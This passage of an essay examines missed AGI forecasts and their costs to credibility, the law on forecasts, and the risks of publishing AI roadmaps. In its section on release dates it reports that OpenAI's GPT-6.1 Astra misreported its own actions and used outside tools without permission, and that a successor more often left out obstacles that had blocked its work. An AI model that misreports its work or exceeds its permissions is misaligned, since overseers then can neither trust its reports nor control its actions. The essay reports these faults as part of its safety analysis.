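In 2020 Goertzel explained that OpenCog had never received the money it needed. He had tried to raise it in 2016 and failed. The missed 2012 date may have discouraged investors, but by 2016 they could also invest in neural networks, a popular alternative that had just beaten one of the world's best Go players.

The lapse didn't stop Goertzel from raising money elsewhere. In December 2017 his next venture, SingularityNET, sold about $36 million of digital tokens in roughly a minute. The company was building a marketplace for AI services as well as supporting OpenCog, and it sold the tokens at the height of a cryptocurrency boom, so the sale is weak evidence of what buyers thought of the 2011 schedule. It does weaken the explanation that the schedule lapsed because money never came, at least for the later years. By 2024 Goertzel considered it plausible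 that human-level AGI would arrive between 2027 and 2032.

A lack of money should slow a good plan down, which outsiders can test. As an invented example, suppose the schedule had assumed 20 developers, so that the toddler stage needed 40 person-years of work by the end of 2012. A team of five would do that much work by the end of 2018. If the toddler-level agent still hadn't appeared, the design would start to look like the cause of the delay. But a small team may lack a skill that extra time can't replace, and if tricky cognitive synergy holds, a half-funded system might show nothing at all. The funding explanation therefore fits almost any result unless the project says beforehand what a smaller budget should produce.

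OpenCog could have written its schedule in units of funded work. The following version is invented too.

| Funded work since January 2011 | Result due | Chance of success | If the project misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 person-years | Two components together do a task that neither can do alone | 70% | Developers publish what went wrong and revise the plan for joining components |
| 40 person-years | An agent passes the virtual preschool test | 30% | An outside reviewer examines the design before the team grows |
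| 150 person-years | The system designs and interprets a biology experiment that a journal accepts | 10% | The project stops promising dates for human-level AGI |

The project would also have to publish how many person-years it had paid for. At the end of 2012 it might then have reported that it had funded 12 person-years, that the first result was due and that the second wasn't. Readers who want a calendar date also need to know the chance that the money arrives. If the project had a 25 per cent chance of funding 40 person-years by the end of 2012, and a 30 per cent chance of success with that much work, its chance of a toddler-level agent by then was 7.5 per cent. Few people would put that figure on a roadmap, but it would have been more useful to a donor than "by 2012".

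### How *AI 2027* became a prediction about 2027

People who forecast AGI but don't build it can't blame a missed date on a lack of funding, and they can lose credibility even before the date arrives. Many readers of *AI 2027* took the year in its title as the date its authors expected AGI.

The authors considered 2027 only the mode, or most likely single year. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50 per cent, can be much later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving before 2027, 18 per cent in 2027, 14 per cent in 2028, 11 per cent in 2029 and 8 per cent in 2030, with the remaining 44 per cent spread over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median falls in 2030, and the forecaster sees a 77 per cent chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2027.

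When the AI 2027 scenario appeared in April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved to 2028. It suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would probably go more slowly. That explanation reached far fewer people than the title. On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's website saying that they didn't know when AGI would arrive and that their medians had been later than 2027.

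At the end of December the group published a new forecasting model with later dates. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had gone from 2028 to December 2030, about two and a half years later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and had set 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. Readers would have concluded that the forecast had slipped by six or seven years.

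Most of the difference came from comparing unlike things. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), from AI Futures Project, the nonprofit Kokotajlo founded, lists mistakes the group found in the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and other outlets. Reporters had compared the old mode with the new model's output. They had also assumed that the dates on the model's website were Kokotajlo's, when the default settings were those of his more cautious colleague Eli Lifland. The group accepted some of the blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently. Kokotajlo has also said that, in hindsight, "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been a better title for *AI 2027*.

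AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", soon moved both forecasters' median dates for AGI earlier again, by about a year and a half. The forecasters had added new models to their data and concluded that the length of the coding tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half.

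| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* appears) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The upper end would return the median to 2027.

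The "delay" of January 2026 looks fairly small in the table. Lifland had made his date 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025, then moved it four years later. Large changes in both directions are a reason to distrust any single date, but they don't fit the accusation that the group keeps postponing a failed prophecy.

### How people received the revisions

In January 2026 eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described Kokotajlo as a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking the date of humanity's end. Ten months later, in the defence press, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported a shift in the opposite direction, with experts saying that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. A reader who saw only one of these headlines would have a poor idea of how the forecasts had changed.

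Specialists mostly argued about the new evidence and paid little attention to the group's record. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think that people were changing their forecasts too quickly. METR's measurements of progress in automating AI research don't show whether an automated researcher could quickly master every other kind of expert work. People who expect AGI to take a long time often doubt that it could, because data from other fields may be slow to collect.

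Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but thought some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a serious possibility. He also complained that they should have changed their minds months earlier. "Past predictive failures are not what is important," he wrote, because what matters is what happens next. That is true of the danger, which doesn't depend on anyone's record. But a member of Congress who can't assess a forecasting model has to decide whom to believe, and past accuracy is one of the few things a non-specialist can check.

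The AI Futures Project seems to have kept its access to policymakers. Axios, which received the group's next big report in advance in July 2026, reported in *First look* (2026) that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*. In September, after the forecast dates had moved both later and earlier, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee, according to the group's website. His public change of mind hadn't disqualified him as a witness, though the invitation doesn't show how many senators believed him.

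In August the group also changed what would count as a miss. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that its forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. The authors hadn't been clear about this before, and their assumptions had differed. The condition makes sense for people campaigning to slow AI down, since success would otherwise make their forecasts wrong. It also resembles OpenCog's condition about funding. If governments restrict AI a little and AGI doesn't arrive, the authors will need to show how much of the delay the restrictions caused.

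### Do false alarms make later warnings easier to ignore?

People who worry about AI risk have long feared that if early warnings didn't come true, no one would listen when the danger became real. The LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028* raises the concern that a scenario with a very short timeline might both exhaust people and amount to "crying wolf". An *AI 2027* co-author replied that he had honestly believed in the short timeline. This answers the charge of scaremongering, but a sincere warning that proves wrong may still exhaust the people who hear it.

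The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who announced that AGI was near gave AI companies free publicity, helped to make them rich and persuaded the American government that it had to control the technology. He feared a "boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive". Marcus also wants more work on AI safety, even if AGI is 10 or 20 years away. His point about publicity is plausible, though the companies' own products were probably a better advertisement. Some of his evidence against short timelines is now less convincing. In the summer of 2025 he cited AI's weaknesses in reasoning and planning, but AI systems have since solved research problems in mathematics that people had failed to solve for decades.

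Officials used the argument before the scenario's date had arrived. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after Altman had compared it to a "PhD-level expert", and many users found it disappointing. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which reproduces part of an article for MIT Technology Review, quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, calling the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". Kokotajlo called such statements "deranged and/or dishonest". One underwhelming model in 2025 could not refute a forecast about 2027 or 2028. OpenAI had oversold GPT-5, and the disappointment also hurt people who were warning about the technology.

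Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the same magazine that the case for safety work "isn't about imminence". That is a good defence for people who never gave a date, but it is less helpful to a group that put one in a title.

A missed forecast should damage trust more if the forecaster was more confident. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be well informed or merely alarmist, and that an alarmist's predictions come true 1 per cent of the time. If the forecaster gives an event a 20 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, the listener's confidence that the forecaster is well informed should fall only from 50 to about 45 per cent, because even a well-informed forecaster would miss 80 per cent of the time. If the forecaster had given it a 90 per cent chance, that confidence should fall to about 9 per cent. Kokotajlo and colleagues stand to lose much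 less trust if their forecast for 2027 doesn't come true and people know the probability they gave it, which the headlines left out.

Research on weather warnings gives some idea of how people react to false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had volunteers decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. Volunteers who received more false alarms trusted the advice less, although modest differences in the false alarm rate didn't much affect their decisions. Telling them the probability of frost improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

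Those volunteers learned the outcome at once and had many chances to recalibrate. Warnings about AGI are rarer, and people may disagree for years about whether one has failed. A commenter on *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, another LessWrong post, predicts that the AI risk movement could lose a lot of credibility if language models turn out not to lead to superintelligence. The commenter then doubts whether credibility works that way, since it often doesn't elsewhere, but still suggests that prominent people who worry about AI and expect it to take longer should say so now. If the early forecasts fail, the public will have someone to listen to whose forecast hasn't failed.

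### What lapsed dates have cost Musk and Altman

Company leaders have missed dates more often and more publicly than OpenCog did, and investors have given them far more money.

| Statement | What happened | What followed for funding |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2019: Tesla will have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car | Tesla's share price rose about eightfold in 2020, and it sold about $12 billion of new shares |
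| Musk, 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | AI Forecast Ledger marked it as missed | xAI, his AI company, raised $20 billion in January 2026 |
| Sam Altman, January 2025: AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and change what companies produce | AI Forecast Ledger marked it as missed | OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion in October 2025 to $730 billion in February 2026 |

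Investors evidently didn't punish these lapses much, but they had other things to consider. Tesla sold half a million cars in 2020 and made its first annual profit. OpenAI's revenue was growing very quickly, and agents became useful, though somewhat late. Todd found that company leaders' short-term promises about AI were generally only a little too optimistic. An investor who refused to fund OpenAI because agents arrived in 2026 instead of 2025 would have made an expensive mistake.

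OpenCog had no comparable business, so when it missed a date, potential backers had little else to judge it by. The same lapse can therefore barely affect a company with a popular product but badly damage a small research project, even if the project stated its caveats more carefully.

Missed timelines can also damage trust, which is harder to measure than funding. In July 2023 Musk acknowledged his reputation by calling himself "the boy who cried FSD", referring to Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. In the same conversation he predicted that the software would drive better than people by the end of that year. Some customers had paid as much as $15,000 for it, and several sued. Unlike shareholders, they had no rising share price to make up for the delay.

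### What researchers have measured in other industries

Investors can compare a manager's profit forecast with the actual figure a few months later, so researchers have much better data on these forecasts than on AGI timelines. Hutton and Stocken, in *Prior Forecasting Accuracy and Investor Reaction to Management Earnings Forecasts*, found that share prices respond more strongly to a new forecast if the company's earlier ones were accurate, and if it has a longer record. Investors therefore take less notice of forecasts from a manager with a poor record. An AGI project with one or two settled milestones has hardly any record, so it might gain a lot from a few small ones that come due early.

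A missed forecast may also harm the manager who made it. Lee, Matsunaga and Park (2012), in *Management Forecast Accuracy and CEO Turnover*, found that chief executives of poorly performing companies were more likely to lose their jobs if their forecasts had been far from the result in either direction. The link to poor performance fits the experience of Musk and Altman, whose companies were growing when their predicted dates passed.

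In *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 companies that announced a product would be late. The announcement reduced a company's market value by 5.25 per cent on average. Some of that fall represents sales the company will lose to competitors, so not all of it is a penalty for missing the announced date.

An early announcement can also benefit the company that makes it, even if the product is late. In *Truth or Consequences*, Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) examined "vaporware", software that companies announced long before they could deliver it. Their model and data suggest that some companies did this deliberately, to discourage rivals from entering the same market. An announcement can keep a rival out before anybody notices the delay, so a company may not regret missing the date. Nobody has shown that an AI laboratory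 announced an AGI date for this reason, and such a date might well make rivals hurry instead.

### When does the law treat a missed forecast as a wrong?

American law gives listed companies broad protection when their forecasts turn out wrong. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, shareholders generally can't win damages over a forecast if the company labelled it as one and included meaningful warnings about what could change the result. Even without good warnings, shareholders must prove that whoever made the forecast actually knew it was false. The protection applies only to private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, can still take action. It also covers only statements about the future, so it doesn't protect a company that lies about what its system can do today.

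Congress excluded initial public offerings, in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time. A company that has been listed for years has published audited results, and analysts have compared its earlier forecasts with what happened. Buyers in a first offering have little of this information, while the company has a strong reason to sound optimistic. Hutton and Stocken's result supports the distinction, since investors use a company's record to decide how far to believe it.

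Companies that don't yet file regular reports with the regulator can't use the statutory protection either. If OpenAI misled a private investor about its March 2028 target, the investor could sue under the general ban on securities fraud. OpenAI could respond with an older rule, developed by judges, that clear warnings can protect a company from liability for a forecast. It would be most likely to lose if its own researchers had told it the date was impossible. It would also look bad in court if a company had said "we will" in public while privately estimating a 30 per cent chance, which is another reason to publish the estimate.

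Shareholders and customers both sued Tesla over self-driving, and the customers got further. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a case in which shareholders accused Musk and the company of exaggerating the technology, partly because many of the statements were about future plans. In August 2025 another judge in the same court allowed Californian buyers to sue as a group over Tesla's claims that their cars already had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves. Those claims were about equipment the customers had bought, so they were easier to treat as statements of fact than as forecasts.

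Apple had a similar problem with AI features. In June 2024 it presented a more capable version of its assistant Siri that would use personal information to answer questions and act inside other apps, and then advertised these features with the iPhone 16. In March 2025 it announced that they would be delayed. Customers sued within weeks, arguing that they had bought phones for features that didn't exist, and shareholders sued in June. An AGI project that publishes a research milestone but doesn't use it to sell anything faces much less risk from customers.

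### Explaining, moving the date, redefining or saying nothing

A team that misses a date can explain why, set a new date, redefine success or keep quiet. These responses often overlap.

Explanations help only if people find them believable. Barton and Mercer (2005), in *To Blame or Not to Blame*, gave financial analysts accounts of a company's poor results, some of which blamed temporary outside causes. A plausible explanation made the analysts more optimistic about the company, but an implausible one made them more pessimistic than no explanation at all, partly because they thought less of its managers. "We were not funded" would be fairly convincing with a public record of the budget OpenCog had asked for and received, but without one a sceptic can dismiss it as an excuse.

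Moving the date is reasonable when the project also publishes the evidence for the change, because readers can then see what the forecaster has learned. The AI Futures Project did this several times in a year, and Anthropic did it when it postponed its security projects. Musk has moved the date for self-driving almost every year without giving outsiders much reason to believe the new one.

Redefining a goal can fix a bad test, but it can also hide a missed target. In 2024 Tesla began calling its software "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", a more accurate name and an admission by the company that the software isn't what the old name promised. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and in August he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". He may be right about the term, but once a company stops using it, nobody can hold the company to that goal.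 A project that needs a new definition can avoid suspicion that it is hiding a miss by reporting once how it did under the old one.

Saying nothing about a missed timeline is the easiest response in the short run, and OpenAI came close to it when it ended Superalignment without accounting for the computing power it had promised. Research on ordinary products suggests that silence can hurt shareholders later. Sorescu, Shankar and Kushwaha (2007), in *New Product Preannouncements and Shareholder Value*, found that companies that announced products early earned better long-run returns for shareholders if they then kept the market informed about progress. Companies with good news are also more willing to give updates, so the updates may not have caused the higher returns.

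The evidence favours explaining a miss promptly and giving a new date with a probability, but it is thin for AGI projects. The studies concern profits, software and frost, where results arrive within months or years and people broadly agree on what happened. Among AGI forecasters, the AI Futures Project is the best-documented case of open revision. It kept its audience, but AI was advancing quickly at the time, which may have helped it more than its candour did. Musk did nearly the opposite and still kept his investors.

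A project like OpenCog could still follow this advice with little effort. In January 2013, its developers could have published a page stating how many person-years they had funded, which of a toddler's skills their agent had and lacked, and how likely they now thought they were to reach the next stage. A donor could then have compared that page with the one for January 2014.

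## Could publishing milestones do harm, and should the law require it?

A page of published milestones would help a donor decide whether to keep giving. Rivals, foreign governments and thieves could read it too, and the developers might rush to meet its dates before their system was safe. These dangers hardly arose for a project as small as OpenCog, but they could be serious for a laboratory close to AGI.

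### Can a roadmap speed up rivals?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed the danger from rivals in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness about a project's goals and safety techniques was probably good in both the short and the long run. But he thought openness about science and source code, and possibly about capabilities, could shrink the leading project's advantage around the time advanced AI arrives.

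The leading laboratory needs its head start to make time for safety work. Suppose a laboratory is 12 months ahead and needs eight months to make its system safe. It can do the work and still finish first. If its publications help the runner-up gain six months, only six months of its lead remain, and it can no longer do both.

A staged roadmap contains information from several of Bostrom's categories. "Human-level AGI by 2021" is mainly a goal, shared by dozens of other projects, while instructions for joining two components are science. Bostrom's argument therefore counts much more against publishing a roadmap's technical detail than against publishing its goal. Publishing a date falls somewhere in between, because the date gives some indication of how much of the work the project has already done.

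In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can go faster by neglecting safety, and found that the danger grew when teams knew more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety could put it ahead. But the teams in the model can't negotiate, and no government restrains them.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for American law, takes nearly the opposite view, that a lack of shared measurements and transparency could intensify competition. A lack of information had that effect in the late 1950s, when many American politicians wanted more missiles because they believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. Satellite photographs later showed that it had only a handful of long-range missiles. The effect of accurate information depends on how close the race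 really is, because it calms people who have overestimated their rivals but alarms those who have underestimated them.

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, worried more about governments than companies. In 1932 no amount of money would have bought the United States an atomic bomb by 1935, because physicists hadn't yet divided the problem into parts that separate teams could solve. By 1942 they had reached that stage, which Levin and Maas call the "runway". At their peaks, the bomb project and the Apollo moon programme each took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP, equivalent to roughly $80 billion a year in 2020. A government that believed AGI had reached the same stage might spend on that scale. Because it would expect its rivals to be able to do the same, it might start at once even if it wasn't sure AGI had reached that stage.

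A good technical roadmap is very close to the list of sub-problems a government would need for a crash program to build AGI, and even a bad roadmap could start a race. Levin and Maas think DARPA began its Strategic Computing program because it wrongly believed that the remaining problems were clear enough to solve with a large, well-funded effort.

Levin and Maas still wanted researchers to develop public measures of how near the runway is. Such measures could give warning and help democratic governments judge whether a rival had secretly started a project. They thought this benefit probably outweighed the danger of prompting governments to start projects of their own. They were defending measures of how close AGI is, though, which a project can publish without publishing its plan for getting there.

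Keeping a roadmap secret may also hide less than its owners hope. In 2020 Levin and Maas treated the absence of any laboratory with multibillion-dollar annual funding as evidence that nobody could see the way to AGI. In 2026 Amazon alone put $50 billion into OpenAI, and a foreign government can take that as a sign that someone now sees a way. Stopping publication can also reveal a project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

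There is little direct evidence that publishing an AI plan speeds up rivals. Japan's Fifth Generation is the best case, since it helped persuade other governments to fund their own AI programmes. Laboratories certainly watch one another. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, but a competitor's roadmap wouldn't trigger that policy. Laboratories didn't automatically match each other's caution either. When OpenAI paused some model work in August 2026, Anthropic had just insisted that its own safeguards were solid enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

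### Methods and weaknesses

A technical roadmap can show competitors which approach works before they have spent money on the alternatives. Even announcing a result without the method helps them a little, because it shows that the result is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept most of the method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar scores four months later. DeepSeek may already have been working on the same idea, so it is unclear how much time the announcement saved it.

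Safety roadmaps carry a different risk, which is that they could help thieves time an attack. Anthropic's July 2027 goal for security at data centres, for example, could encourage a thief to act before then. The usual remedy is to leave out details, but this gives people less information with which to check the claim.

Computer security researchers have a reasonable compromise for a similar problem. They tell a manufacturer about a flaw privately, often allow 90 days for a repair, and then publish. A laboratory could likewise show unfinished security work to an auditor and describe it publicly once it is complete.

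Publishing results usually reveals less to competitors than publishing plans. Fortune called OpenAI's September post on its AI agents "unusually granular", but no competitor could have built the agents from it.

### Can a public date rush a release?

A date creates pressure because people notice immediately when it is missed, whereas the harm from a hurried release may appear months later or not at all. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a May launch date. Staff told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners. If the staff were right, a launch date for an ordinary product distorted the testing, and a promised date for AGI would presumably create more pressure.

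In September 2026, OpenAI put safety concerns ahead of a planned launch date. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that the company had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less reliably honest about what it had or hadn't done. It was also more prone to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. This second fault may be related to the improvement, since OpenAI said it had to balance the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

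Missing October was safer for the people who would have used the model in ChatGPT and Codex. It is harder to say how much safer the replacement was. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked its work.

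The case only partly tests deadline pressure. October seems to have been an internal plan that the public heard about only when OpenAI abandoned it. OpenAI therefore had less to lose by missing the date than a company that had promised it to customers or shareholders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledges that its stricter requirements are slowing releases, which is easier to admit when the company hasn't publicly committed to a date.

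### When should a delay count as success?

Reporters disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed a model or cancelled one. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that the company had confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. A roadmap that promised that model by the end of October would never have been met, while one that promised a successor to GPT-6 Astra would have been met about two and a half weeks late. Projects should therefore tie milestones to the ability they hope to reach rather than to one model.

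They also need to publish the safety conditions for a release along with the date. There are then four possible results.

| Is the model ready by the date? | Does it meet the safety conditions? | What the laboratory does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Releases it | Target met |
| Yes | No | Holds it back | Target missed, but the safeguard worked |
| Yes | No | Releases it anyway | Target met, but the safeguard failed |
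| No | Not yet tested | Keeps working | Ordinary lapse |

Unless developers write down their conditions in advance, outsiders can't tell whether a late project belongs in the second row or the fourth, and any developer can cite safety as the reason for a delay. GPT-6.1 Astra appears to belong in the second row. OpenAI identified the two faults, but the news reports give no score for either and no pass mark.

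As a hypothetical example, it would have been enough for OpenAI to write in August that it planned to release the next model by 31 October, provided that the model misreported its actions no more often than GPT-6 Astra and exceeded its permissions in fewer than one in 200 test tasks. An outside evaluator would run the tests and keep the tasks secret so that nobody could train the model on them. If the model failed, OpenAI would say so within a week and name the test. OpenAI could then cancel the release and miss its target date without breaking its commitment.

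The notice should also explain when the delay will end. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was slowing development but, as TechSpot noted, did not say when the slowdown had begun or when normal work would resume. The company later gave some of this information, saying that it had held back some large training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set stricter safety and security requirements, and that it had restarted the main one on 28 August. The original announcement would have been more informative if it had included that condition.

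Finally, readers need to know which work has stopped. After new restrictions on Astra took effect on 7 August, the computing power OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in a week. Increases for other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. The restrictions may have made Astra safer to train, but they hardly reduced OpenAI's total reinforcement learning.

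### What OpenAI wants the law to require

OpenAI wrote in its September post on the research intern that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI". Three days later, its chief global affairs officer asked Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned, and wanted governments to agree on standards for when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

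The June blueprint is more detailed and would make rather less public than the September post suggests. Companies would publish reports describing *how* they track progress toward RSI, with redactions for security and trade secrets. The measurements would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, and CAISI-certified outside assessors would check the measurements periodically. The blueprint doesn't require a company to publish a plan or a date, so OpenAI could have kept its March 2028 target private.

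CAISI would also have to test the most capable models before release, though it could only recommend changes. If CAISI did not finish in time, the company could release the model without penalty. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, a post on Zvi's blog, notes that it is unclear what should happen if the tests suggest a model is too dangerous. In roadmap terms, the blueprint would create a milestone (the tests) without a trigger (a required response to the results).

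A critique from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes the blueprint as "a list of obligations" that is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Companies can't publish comparable figures for RSI until someone decides how to measure it, and OpenAI concedes that policymakers have no reliable way to do so. OpenAI's figures for spending on agents and their running time grew at very different rates, so a company could choose whichever suited its argument.

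OpenAI has its own interests here. Its blueprint would override state laws on the same risks. It also asks for a legal duty to report incidents of the kind its own models had just caused, as The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* points out. But a company that discloses alone may help competitors that disclose nothing in return, so even a selfish company could sincerely want the same rule for everyone. An American law would remove that disadvantage among American laboratories, but it wouldn't bind Chinese ones.

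### What existing rules require

The European Union comes closest to requiring a forecast. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the chapter on safety divide serious risks into tiers. They must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

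That covers the date and probability of a checkable milestone, which most AGI roadmaps lack. But each company defines its own tiers, and the full document goes to the EU's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary. A company can also have more than one set of definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the AI Act, may define catastrophic risk differently from the company's older Preparedness Framework, so readers need to know which document a threshold comes from.

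California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't require forecasts. Its strictest rules apply to companies that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new model. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. This makes one part of a good milestone, the rule for revising it, a legal requirement for safety frameworks. Companies must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, an amount a trillion-dollar company could easily afford.

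New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. The New York act allows only 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect in January 2027. Neither state requires companies to announce when they expect to reach a given capability.

Both laws also leave a gap before release. California requires the public report when a company makes a model available to others. The company sends summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally to the state's emergency office, which doesn't have to publish them. GPT-6.1 Astra never reached customers, so SB 53 didn't require a public report on it. People learned about its faults because a journalist found out and OpenAI confirmed the story.

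### Reporting results and publishing plans

In Time magazine in 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that a laboratory tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan, instead of waiting until it releases the model. Kokotajlo had supported an earlier Californian AI safety bill that Ball opposed, but both wanted laboratories to be more transparent.

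OpenAI did something similar in August 2026. On 7 August it found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and by 18 August, before the model's release, it had told the public. A law could make such disclosure routine. The weak point is that disclosure depends on the laboratory's own plan, so a company that raises a threshold has less to disclose. Anthropic raised its threshold for automated research in February.

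Kokotajlo and Ball asked for reports of what a laboratory had already achieved. In a staged roadmap, a laboratory also announces what it intends to achieve and by when, which has different effects.

| | Result already reached | Plan with a date |
|---|---|---|
| Help to rivals | Proves that something is possible and shows how close the leader is | May also show which steps to take and how soon |
| Risk to secrets | Small if the laboratory publishes scores without methods | Larger if it lists technical steps or unfinished security work |
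| Pressure to release early | Little, since no date is at stake | Considerable, unless safety conditions accompany the date |
| Warning to the public | Late, but reliable if outsiders check it | Earlier, but often wrong |
| Easiest way to cheat | Avoid running the test | Choose a vague goal or a distant date |

The case for a legal duty to publish is much stronger for results than for forecasts. Regulators can specify a test, require companies to run it at regular intervals so that they can't avoid reporting bad results, and punish false reports. But punishing a company for an honest forecast that turns out wrong would be unfair, and companies would protect themselves by choosing dates decades away. A compulsory roadmap would also force a laboratory with no real plan to invent one.

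Reports of results may come too late to be of much use. A government needs a year or more to train inspectors, strengthen hospitals' computer systems or negotiate a treaty, and a new capability may have consequences much sooner than that. People who have to prepare also need forecasts, even unreliable ones.

### Telling a regulator in confidence

Companies could give officials those forecasts without competitors seeing them, roughly as the EU Code provides. A regulator could ask why two companies with similar models expect the same capability three years apart. It could also score each company's probabilities as the dates pass and give less weight to companies that forecast poorly.

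If companies gave their forecasts privately to a regulator, it could publish the median without naming anyone. For example, if five companies gave 10, 20, 35, 40 and 70 per cent as the chance that somebody will have an automated AI researcher by the end of 2028, the regulator could publish 35 per cent. That would warn hospitals and schools about as well as a company's own announcement, and no laboratory would have a public date to defend. But it wouldn't help a donor choose between projects or let voters see whether a particular company had kept its word.

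Confidential reporting also requires an agency with enough skilled staff to understand the reports, and OpenAI acknowledges in its blueprint that CAISI would need time to build that capacity. An office that held every laboratory's plans would be an obvious target for spies.

Confidential reporting keeps a forecast from rival companies but gives it to a government, and Levin and Maas expect governments to be the ones that start a race. Under the blueprint, CAISI would discuss what it learned with national security agencies. A private report that AGI was probably two years away might persuade those agencies to begin a secret project. The blueprint also proposes that democratic countries develop shared ways to evaluate and communicate progress toward RSI, which could make secrecy harder among allies. This would do less to reassure China, which would have to guess what American officials had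 read.
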